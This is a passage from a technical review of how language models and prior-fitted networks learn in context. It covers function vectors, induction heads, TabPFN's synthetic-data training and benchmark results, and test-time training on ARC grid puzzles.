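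But the tasks favoured this result, because the models already knew capitals, translations and past tenses. Compressing demonstrations into one vector also doesn't imply recall, since least squares reduces a dataset to a few coefficients too. Hendel and colleagues call the step from demonstrations to vector a "learning algorithm".

Function vectors can sometimes be combined, which suggests that the model has more than a fixed list of tasks. Todd and colleagues added the vector for copying the last item in a list to the one for giving the first item's capital, then subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with ten demonstrations.

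Neither study explains how the model computes the vector from the demonstrations or how later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides what each demonstration contributes. To avoid this, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate function vector from each prompt.

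Function vectors also seem less important when the answer depends on understanding a passage. Wang, Tse and Zhu found that, in models with about a billion weights, function vectors contributed more to recalling facts, such as a country's currency, than to classifying text, for example by sentiment. The heads with the largest effects often differed between the two kinds of task.

### Removing both kinds of head

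Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors. In each of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, they took the top 2% of heads of each kind. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. Still, the function-vector heads behaved more like induction heads than most other heads did, and vice versa.

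This similarity had probably distorted earlier removal experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy with ten demonstrations fell only slightly. In models with over a billion weights, the drop was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

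On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which compares loss at early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different things. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Yin and Steinhardt picked function-vector heads for their effect on correct answers to language tasks, and induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. They tested on different tasks from those they used to pick heads, but many of the test tasks were of the same general type.

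The two kinds of head may have a common origin. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that copying gives a model a simple way to start using its context, and that a more abstract mechanism later develops from it. Removing function-vector heads that showed little induction still hurt performance a lot, which counts against the alternative explanation that these heads do both jobs.

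### Finding the labels and choosing between them

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in prompts. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for each. In a model's output step, each token has a direction, and the token becomes more likely the further the model's final vector points in that direction. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies along the directions of the task's labels. Its learning score measures how far that part points towards the correct label and away from the wrong ones.

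For example, suppose "positive" and "negative" have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "positive" is correct. A head that outputs (2, 2) has a recognition score of √8, or about 2.8, but its learning score is 0 because it promotes both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, −1) has a lower recognition score of √2, or about 1.4, but it favours "positive" by 2, so its learning score is 2/√2, which is also about 1.4.

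The study covered six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B eight demonstrations from each of seven classification datasets and removed the top 3% of heads of each kind.

| Heads removed | Answers that are one of the task's labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition heads | Fall from nearly 100% to about 20% | Falls drastically |
| Learning heads | Fall by about 10% | Falls by about 30% |

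Two further tests support the separation. In one, Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing learning heads then had little effect, but removing recognition heads still greatly harmed performance. In the other, they replaced the labels with symbols such as 0 and 1. Removing the recognition heads for the original labels then had little effect, but removing learning heads still lowered accuracy.

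In another experiment, adding the recognition heads' outputs to prompts without demonstrations restored accuracy on classification, while adding the learning heads' outputs helped less. The learning heads' outputs helped more when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels.

Induction heads were mostly involved in recognition. Removing them made the model fail to produce the task's labels, much as removing recognition heads did. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result, because many of the removed heads were in both groups.

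The main experiment does not fully support the name "task learning". A model can choose "positive" over "negative" because it learned in pretraining what a favourable review sounds like, and Pan and colleagues would have counted that as recognition. The learning heads in fact attended mostly to the new input, while the recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels. The test with replaced labels is better evidence of learning, though the model may have learned only new names for familiar classes.

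### Representations that come and go

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the transfer experiment with vectors from different places in a prompt of alternating questions and answers. Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights did not simply build up one representation of the task and keep improving it, as a model that learns gradually from its prompt might be expected to do. The results were largely the same in Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights.

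Vectors that could transfer a task appeared mainly at the colon just before an answer. Vectors from other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" before a question, usually transferred almost nothing. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at nearly all of these tokens. Information about the task therefore persists through the prompt, but the form that makes the model perform the task appears mainly just before an answer.

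Vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours or the fruits in a short list. The models got much better at counting with more demonstrations, but even a vector taken after 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy when transferred. When a prompt combined several tasks, the vector before the answer usually supported only the first task, and vectors for later tasks formed at the commas between answers.

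Li and colleagues changed one token at one layer, so they could have missed representations spread over several tokens or layers. The counting result shows why a failed transfer doesn't mean the model failed to learn. It also shows that task vectors may not work on tasks with many steps, even though they work on one-word tasks.

### Four circuits in a small transformer

Testing whether a task vector always means recall is easier when we know exactly which tasks a model has stored. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains. Each chain moves at random between ten states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The model used one of four circuits, depending on the number of chains and the amount of training.

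| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the context | Predict the common states | Predict what has usually followed the current state |
| Identify a stored chain | Match the frequencies to a chain, then use its stored probabilities | Match the pairs to a chain, then use its stored probabilities |

For example, after the sequence A B A C A B A, the circuit at the top right predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, because B has followed A twice and C once. This circuit is a version of the induction head that averages over all earlier matches, and it works on chains the model has never seen.

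The circuit at the bottom right instead turns each neighbouring pair into a vector and averages these into a task vector. A feed-forward part then combines the task vector with the current state to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from one chain with that from another, the model followed the other chain's probabilities. The vector seemed to represent how likely each stored chain was, rather than the frequencies in the sequence, which makes this a literal case of task recognition.

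The same design can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model with this circuit and no way to form an induction head. With enough training chains, it came close to the best possible predictions on new ones. This required a task vector of about 100 numbers, enough to hold the probability of every move between the ten states, and a feed-forward part powerful enough to read it. With few training chains, the model memorised them even if its vector was large enough. A task vector can therefore describe a new task as well as point to a stored one, and a successful transfer between prompts doesn't show which of these the vector does.

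The experiments also help to explain why studies disagree about whether generalisation lasts. Early in training, the model always predicted the common states, which also works on new chains but ignores the order of the states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model then memorised them first and the induction circuit never formed. With more, the induction circuit formed first, but the model could still switch to memorising later. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch stops happening at about 7,000 chains, when the model can no longer store and retrieve them all. Slowing down the induction circuit's training roughly doubled the 94-chain threshold, as expected if the outcome depends on which circuit forms faster.

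### Recall or learning?

The internal evidence supports both recall and learning, but for language models the case for recall is stronger. Inserted vectors make models perform tasks they already know, and this has been tested in models with up to 70 billion weights, compared with 34 billion for the removal experiments. Induction heads can use new pairings, including pairings of random tokens, but they do so by copying what followed a similar item, which is a limited kind of learning. None of these interventions isolates a circuit in a language model that works out an unfamiliar rule, as the small transformers trained on regression do when they fit a line.

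A model may also use both recall and learning on the same prompt. Gao and Gao describe a signal in Qwen3 models that indicates whether the prompt contains something worth retrieving. They suggest that this signal could determine whether a model uses its context at all, before other heads weigh the context against what the model learned in pretraining. None of these studies examined the internals of the commercial systems that do best on unfamiliar tasks.

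## Can a pretrained learner beat algorithms designed by hand?

The developers of a prior-fitted network choose its training tasks to produce a learner for a particular kind of problem, whereas a language model learns to use demonstrations as a by-product of predicting text. The most successful prior-fitted networks predict one column of a table from the others. For example, each row might describe a patient, and the network would predict whether the patient has a disease from columns such as age and blood pressure. Statisticians and computer scientists have refined algorithms for this problem for decades, so it is a demanding test of whether training can produce a better one.

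### Training on invented datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. It works as follows:

1. Write a program that generates random datasets. The program's choices define the prior.
2. Generate one dataset and hide the labels of some rows.
3. Give the network the other rows with their labels, along with the inputs of the hidden rows, and let it assign a probability to each possible label.
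4. Adjust the weights so that the hidden labels become more probable. Then generate a new dataset and repeat, up to many millions of times.
5. Fix the weights. Put a real dataset in the context, add the rows to predict, and read off the answers from a single forward pass.

As with text, the network minimizes its average log loss by matching the posterior predictive, here under the prior that the program defines. For example, suppose a hidden label is positive in 70% of the synthetic datasets that contain the same labelled rows and the same input. Predicting 50% then gives an average loss of 0.69, predicting 90% gives 0.76, and predicting 70% gives 0.61, the lowest possible loss.

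Unlike in pretraining on text, researchers choose this prior. To train a prior-fitted network, they need only a program that can produce samples from it. Older methods of approximating a posterior require a formula for how probable the data are under each candidate task, and they start a new calculation for every dataset.

Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions for which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and they got closer as the number of training datasets grew. When the function's smoothness was also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations. Once trained, it was more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other.

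The network has no information about the order of the rows, so reordering them can't change its predictions. LLaMA-7B, by contrast, gave noticeably different probabilities when researchers reordered its demonstrations.

### TabPFN and its causal prior

Several members of the same group then built TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) described its second version in the journal Nature, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on about 100 million synthetic datasets and no real ones. For each dataset, their program

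- picks the number of rows and columns and the level of difficulty;
- draws a random causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop;
- gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise;
- feeds random numbers into the variables at the top of the graph, once for each row, and calculates all the others;
- picks some variables at random to be the columns and another to be the target;
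- distorts some of the values, rounds others and leaves some out.

The program picks the target at random, so the target may be an effect of the visible columns or one of their causes. Both happen in real data. For example, a doctor who diagnoses a disease from its symptoms is predicting a cause from its effects. The training tables also include missing values so that TabPFN learns a way to handle them. Designers of older algorithms had to choose a way themselves.

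TabPFN's attention also suits tables. Each cell has its own vector, which the network updates with information from the other cells in its row, then from those in its column. The order of the columns therefore makes no difference either, and the network can work on larger tables than it saw in training.

The first version handled only classification, with numerical columns and at most ten classes. Later versions added regression and grew quickly. The limits below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that now develops the networks. Where the table gives two sizes, classification and regression had separate networks.

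| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 and 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 and 10 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 and 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

### Against tuned decision trees

Gradient-boosted trees had been the strongest methods for tabular data for about 20 years. They build many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known versions. They have many settings, which users usually tune for each new dataset.

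Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with these and other methods on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets from two existing benchmarks, all with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They split each dataset ten times, using 90% of the rows for training and 10% for testing, and gave each method between 30 seconds and four hours to search for settings. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1.

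| Task | Settings | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification | Tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression | Default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression | Tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

In classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours. The 2.8 seconds exclude two weeks of pretraining on eight graphics processors, which users don't have to repeat. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor in the test, though Hollmann and colleagues report that the other methods did not benefit from one.

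The rescaling makes the differences look larger than they may be in practice. The underlying measure for classification is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the methods' AUCs on some dataset ranged from 0.88 to 0.90, then AUCs of 0.899 and 0.895 would become 0.95 and 0.75. A gap of 0.2 in the table can therefore correspond to an AUC difference of only 0.004. TabPFN won on most of the datasets, but CatBoost won on some.

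### Standings in 2026

*TabArena*, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched in June 2025, gives a broader comparison. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, rejecting the rest because they were duplicates, did not come from a real prediction problem, or had other faults. They rank methods by Elo rating, the system used in chess. A method that is Δ points ahead of another should beat it with probability

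1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. At the launch, pretrained networks led on small datasets, while boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. Ordinary neural networks had caught up with the trees, given enough tuning.

By September 2026, pretrained networks with default settings outperformed every individually tuned method in Prior Labs' tables. The conventional methods below were extensively tuned, and each combined several of its best versions.

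| Method | Elo | Fitting time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 |
| TabFM | 1780 | 17.1 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 |
| RealMLP (a neural network) | 1474 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost | 1394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost | 1352 | 693 |

These ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned LightGBM about 93% of the time, and TabICLv2 about 72%. The approach evidently doesn't depend on one team's prior. TabICLv2 comes from a different research group, and its prior also uses causal models. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* likewise credits a huge amount of synthetic training data for the performance of Google's network, TabFM.

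The order among the leaders is less certain. A slower variant, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, has the highest rating, 1910, but Prior Labs keeps its method secret. TabFM+, an enhanced version of TabFM, is rated below TabPFN-3.5 (1823) but does better on a measure of how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. The margins of error on the leaders' ratings also overlap.

There is also a conflict of interest. Prior Labs produced these tables, and some of TabArena's maintainers disclose that they helped develop TabPFN or TabICLv2. Results from outside groups are therefore especially useful.

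### Results from outside groups

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional methods on twelve medical prediction tasks, such as survival after cancer, with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best conventional method on only two tasks, though most of the differences were within 0.02 AUC. It also typically took five and a half times as long to run.

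Picking the best of twelve methods after seeing the results gives the conventional methods an advantage. A hospital must choose one in advance, and the most frequent winner, LightGBM, came first among the twelve on only six tasks. Shaktah and colleagues also say that TabPFN could not make full use of the largest groups of patients. Still, neither their results nor the 21 earlier medical comparisons they list resemble the wide margins in the Nature paper. Of those 21, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured conventional methods, and seven had results that depended on the task.

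Dataset size seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on small medical datasets (0.842 against 0.828 for diabetes and 0.901 against 0.885 for heart disease) but lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3's relative advantage over CatBoost also tended to shrink as datasets grew.

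The best outside result for TabPFN comes from chip factories, where measurements are scarce. In *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026) used sensor readings to predict properties such as film thickness. Their six datasets had only 241 to 1,226 samples each, but thousands of columns. TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest average error of nine methods on all six, even though the researchers used the test data to choose the other methods' settings. Its error was 30% lower than the next best method's on one dataset and almost the same on another. But it took much longer than the other eight to make each prediction.

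One reason for this pattern is that a good prior helps most when data are scarce, and with enough rows any flexible method can find the structure in the data without one. The other reason is that in many of these networks each row attends to every other row, so ten times as many rows require a hundred times as many comparisons. *CRUMB* (Heredge, Villani and colleagues, 2026) reduced this computation by choosing for each group of similar test rows a small set of training rows that resembled them. With a tenth of the rows in each context, this worked better than choosing rows at random, but using all the rows still gave the best results.

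Very small datasets are also difficult for TabPFN and TabICL, because these models process numbers without any information about what the columns mean. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, a study of medical predictions, argues that such knowledge becomes crucial when there are only tens or hundreds of samples. A language model can learn in pretraining that smoking damages the lungs, whereas a network with a generic prior has to infer this from the rows.

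### New hospitals and later years

TabArena's 51 datasets all suit a random split, where the test rows come from the same source as the training rows (the data are "independent and identically distributed"). Many real problems don't meet this condition. For example, a bank wants to predict next year's fraud from past transactions, and a hospital may want to use a model built on other hospitals' patients.

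In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 142 datasets for such cases, including some whose test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from groups absent from training. The team includes developers of TabPFN and TabICLv2, so it had little incentive to understate these networks' performance. They compared three pretrained networks, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, with eight conventional methods.

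The pretrained networks won clearly on half the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20%. Conventional methods were clearly better on the remaining 42 datasets. Purucker and colleagues then analysed which features of a dataset predicted how well the best pretrained network would rank. Only two were significant, and both predicted a worse rank. These were having more than 100,000 training rows and having test rows from groups absent from the training data. The networks had also seemed weaker at predicting later periods, but 57% of the datasets that required this were also very large.

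A prior-fitted network is likely to be weak on new groups. If the hidden rows in its training always come from the same source as the visible ones, it gets no practice at using data from some hospitals to make predictions for another. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added synthetic datasets with this kind of gap to the prior and also changed the network itself. On the new benchmark, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall and matched the best conventional methods on new groups when there were at most 100,000 rows. Across all table sizes, tuned neural networks still led on new groups and later periods, and they also led on large tables.

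This comparison slightly favoured TabPFN because, on some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave it a column identifying the group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes. In the semiconductor study, Li, Hsieh and Cheng did not test their models in order of production, and they warn that their results may overestimate accuracy on later batches.

### When the prior is wrong

A learner is consistent if its predictions approach the true probabilities as the data grow. Thomas Nagler analysed when prior-fitted networks are consistent in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023). *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) summarises the result: the architecture's symmetries don't guarantee consistency when tasks differ from those in training. For example, a method that predicts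 the average label for every new row has the symmetry of ignoring the order of the rows, but no amount of data will make it right about individual cases.

A subtler problem concerns what these networks learn to calculate. The usual derivation of the posterior predictive assumes that the new input alone gives no clue about the task. Nagler had noted that this requires a prior in which the inputs' distribution is independent of the rule that produces the labels. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp et al., October 2026), which Nagler co-wrote, showed that common priors break this condition. In a causal model, the same random graph produces both the inputs and the labels, so the inputs carry information about the rule.

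Suppose a prior contains two kinds of hospital, both equally likely.

| | Share of patients over 65 | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 10% | 20% |
| Second kind | 90% | 80% |

Within each hospital, age makes no difference to the risk. If a learner has no labelled rows and ignores the new patient's age, it predicts a 50% chance of disease. But a patient over 65 probably comes from the second kind of hospital, so the best prediction under this prior is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Training rewards the 74% prediction, as Kobialka and colleagues confirmed by training a TabICL network on a prior simple enough for them to calculate both predictions exactly.

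The difference between the two answers is not an error if the prior is right, and it disappears for typical patients once the learner has enough rows to identify the hospital. But it makes the predictions harder to explain, because standard tools would show that age matters here, even though age only helps to identify the hospital.

The serious problem arises when the prior is wrong. In a real hospital, 90% of patients might be over 65 but only 20% have the disease, a combination the prior doesn't contain. Every older patient multiplies the odds of the second kind of hospital by nine, while every healthy patient divides them by only four. As the rows accumulate, the ages outweigh the labels, and the learner's predicted risk approaches 80%. A learner that used only the labels to distinguish the two kinds of hospital would have approached the correct 20%.

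Kobialka and colleagues proved that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. This is a worst case, and TabPFN's prior covers far more than two hospitals, so we can't tell from the proof how often real predictions suffer. The same property can also help. A network the team trained to use extra unlabelled rows was more accurate than a comparable network that used only labelled ones.

Pickens and colleagues used TabPFN to help infer the hidden settings of scientific simulators. They found that its internal representations often contained good information about each setting separately but poorly captured how the settings depended on one another.

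### The design that remains

Despite these limits, pretraining has produced a learning algorithm that usually beats the best hand-written ones on small and medium-sized tables whose rows come from one source. TabPFN counts as a learning algorithm under the definition used for language models, because it maps a dataset to a predictor and works across a wide range of tasks. It can't have memorised the answers, because it trained only on synthetic data. It is therefore much clearer evidence of learning than a language model, whose training text might contain the answers.

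People still do much of the designing. Hollmann and colleagues describe their approach as a shift from writing an algorithm's instructions to creating examples of the behaviour they want. People had to decide that causal graphs were a good model of real tables, which functions to put on the arrows and how often values should be missing. When a benchmark exposed a weakness with new groups, the engineers at Prior Labs revised the prior. The training data contained no real tables, but it reflected what the people who wrote the program knew about them.

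A new kind of problem also tends to need a new prior. Seletkov, Hager and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict the time until an event such as a relapse, using data in which some patients leave the study before their outcome is known. For *Survival In-Context*, they wrote a program that generates such data, including the early departures, and trained a network on it. The network matched or outperformed established methods on many real datasets, especially small and medium-sized ones. They call the prior the central modelling assumption because it defines the situations the network learns to handle.

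Hand-designed algorithms and prior-fitted networks both rely on assumptions about the world, but people who design algorithms by hand have to pick assumptions that lead to a workable calculation. For example, nobody has a practical formula for the exact posterior over random causal graphs with missing values. With a prior-fitted network, researchers can choose the assumptions first and let training find a procedure that approximates the posterior.

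A prior-fitted network is trained on a new task every time, whereas a model trained on text can also benefit from memorising, so TabPFN's success is no evidence that predicting text produces an equally good learner. Claude 3 Opus's near-match with linear regression on random functions is more relevant to that question. But TabPFN does make it hard to object to language models on the grounds that a network with fixed weights can't be a first-rate learner. The version published in Nature is one with about ten million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had.

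## Do unfamiliar grid puzzles require changing the weights?

When TabPFN did badly on a new kind of table, its developers revised the prior and trained a new version. A language model given an unfamiliar problem must use its existing weights unless someone retrains it for that problem. Researchers have tried both approaches on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. In 2024 and 2025, leading entries in its contests briefly retrained a model on the test puzzles' own demonstrations. By late 2026, the best commercial models solved over 90% of a harder set of puzzles, apparently without such retraining.

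### A new rule for every puzzle

François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Most benchmarks measure skill at a task, which a developer can produce by supplying enough training data or by building the method into the program. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. ARC tests the ability to acquire new skills by giving each puzzle its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few demonstrations. The rules rely on concepts that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

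The puzzle below is much smaller than a real one. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for an empty cell, and each group of three digits is one row of a 3 × 3 grid.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 200 / 000 / 000 | 002 / 000 / 000 |
| Demonstration 2 | 000 / 300 / 000 | 000 / 003 / 000 |
| Demonstration 3 | 000 / 000 / 040 | 000 / 000 / 040 |
| Test | 005 / 000 / 600 | ? |

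The first demonstration fits at least three rules: turn the grid a quarter clockwise, slide each coloured cell to the right edge, or mirror the grid from left to right. The second demonstration rules out turning, which would have put colour 3 in the top row. The third demonstration rules out sliding, because colour 4 stays in the middle. Mirroring fits all three demonstrations and gives 500 / 000 / 006.

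Real puzzles have two to seven demonstrations, up to ten colours and grids as large as 30 × 30. A solver normally gets two attempts at each test grid, and every cell has to be right.

The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles and 400 public validation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but is much harder for most systems. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests.

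According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the newer benchmark has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. One evaluation set is public. Another is semi-private, meaning a few outside companies may have seen its puzzles when ARC Prize tested their models. The third is private and determines the contest results. At least two people solved each evaluation puzzle within two attempts, though that doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that the solvers needed no prior training.

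### Answering, reasoning and retraining

A language model can answer a puzzle by writing out the test grid as soon as it has read the demonstrations. Any inference it makes about the rule then has to happen inside its forward passes, as in most of the label and regression experiments.

The model can also reason first or search for a program. In the example, it might write a short program that slides coloured cells to the right, run it on the demonstrations, and find that the third output is wrong. It might then try reversing each row, which reproduces all three outputs. The failed program and the test result become part of the context, so this is still in-context learning, although an ordinary computer runs the program. Demonstrations are especially useful here because the model can check every guess against them exactly. However, a wrong program can still pass the check. One that reverses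 rows only in grids with a single coloured cell would reproduce all three outputs but fail on the test grid.

The remaining route is to update the model's weights. In test-time training, a system does this briefly on the task's demonstrations before it answers. Many ARC systems combine these routes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Training on a single puzzle

The most detailed study of this method on ARC-AGI-1 is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024). A puzzle has only a handful of demonstrations to train on, so they turned each puzzle into many small training tasks.

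1. **Hold out one demonstration.** The model reads the others and has to predict the missing output. In symbols, the task made from demonstration j is ({(xₖ, yₖ)} for k ≠ j, xⱼ, yⱼ). The puzzle above gives three such tasks, or six if both orders of the two remaining demonstrations count.
2. **Transform the grids.** Flipping, rotating or recolouring all the grids gives a new puzzle with an equally definite answer. If every grid above is turned a quarter, for example, the rule becomes a mirror from top to bottom. The eight rotations and reflections of a square would turn six tasks into 48, and swapping colours gives many more. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle.
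3. **Train a small adapter.** The original weights stay fixed. To a weight matrix W the method adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and it trains only B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 64, that means about 524,000 new numbers next to 16.8 million old ones, or 3%. Each puzzle gets its own adapter.
4. **Vote.** The model answers several transformed versions of the puzzle, and the system reverses each transformation. It keeps the three commonest answers for each transformation, then submits the two commonest overall.

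The voting worked almost as well as a judge that always picked the right grid if the model had produced it, so most remaining failures must have been puzzles where the model never produced the right grid.

To see which parts of test-time training mattered, Akyürek and colleagues ran a model with one billion weights on 80 validation puzzles. The full method made the model about six times as accurate. They then removed or changed one part at a time.

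| Change to the method | Puzzles lost | Share of those solved by the full method |
|---|---|---|
| No transformed grids in training | 16 | 55% |
| Training on single input-output pairs | 11 | 38% |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 7 | 24% |

The drop in performance from training on single pairs is the most informative result for the dispute about in-context learning. Training on a single pair teaches the model to turn one grid into another, while training on a held-out demonstration teaches it to use the other demonstrations, which will be in its context again at the test grid. The weight updates therefore seem to improve in-context learning on that puzzle rather than replace it. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on a few labelled examples usually worked worse than putting them in the prompt.

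The shared adapter probably did worse because ARC puzzles look alike. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that a single adapter has trouble distinguishing them, so what it learns from one puzzle interferes with what it learns from another.

### How much the updates added

On the full validation set, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1% for a model with eight billion weights. The system that scored 47.1% also transformed the test puzzles and voted among the answers, so the weight updates may not account for the whole gain. Both figures come after ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles, and the model could do little without it.

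| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 validation puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, no test-time training | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuned model with test-time training | 47.1% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 82.8% |

Akyürek and colleagues also applied their method to a model from another team, BARC, which had made its own synthetic puzzles. With the method, that model reached 53.0%. Combining it with a program-writing model from the same team brought the score to about 62%, close to the average person's. The same combination scored only 47.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, and Akyürek and colleagues suspect that these differ more from the training puzzles.

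Models that predict the answer directly had tended to solve different puzzles from models that write programs. BARC's direct-prediction model solved only 42% of the puzzles that its program-writing model could solve. With the new test-time training, the figure was 74%. So a few weight updates let a model that never writes out a rule solve many of the puzzles that can be solved by writing one.

The gain was smaller but easier to interpret on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult text tasks such as matching brackets and ordering adjectives. Akyürek and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B without preliminary fine-tuning or voting. The model scored 40.9% with no demonstrations and 50.5% with ten in its context. Test-time training on the same ten raised this to 57.8%, whereas training on them as single input-output pairs reached only 51.5%. The model therefore did not learn all it could from the ten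 examples by reading them in context, at least when it had to answer directly.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose by at least five points on nine of the 27 tasks and fell by at least two points on two others. Bracket matching was among the tasks that gained most, while accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the updates help a model pick up structural patterns but do little for step-by-step computation, though they call the reason an open question.

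Their models answered without writing out intermediate steps, so the study compares weight updates with direct answers and provides little evidence about how updates compare with reasoning in context. In their table, o3, a model that reasons at length, scored far above every system with test-time training, which suggests that reasoning may work better. But o3's developers had also spent much more on it, so reasoning alone may not explain the difference.

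### The contests of 2024 and 2025

Researchers were late to try language models on these puzzles. In the first large public contest, in 2020, the best entries mostly searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes only gradual progress over the next several years. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest.

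The ARChitects, one of the leading teams, trained an open language model with eight billion weights on transformed grids. They generated candidate answers with a fast search and chose between them with a "product of experts", which multiplies the probabilities the model gives a candidate across different versions of the puzzle. A candidate with a low probability in any version is therefore unlikely to be chosen. For example, a candidate that gets 0.5 in each of three versions has a product of 0.125, so it beats one that gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which has a product of 0.081.

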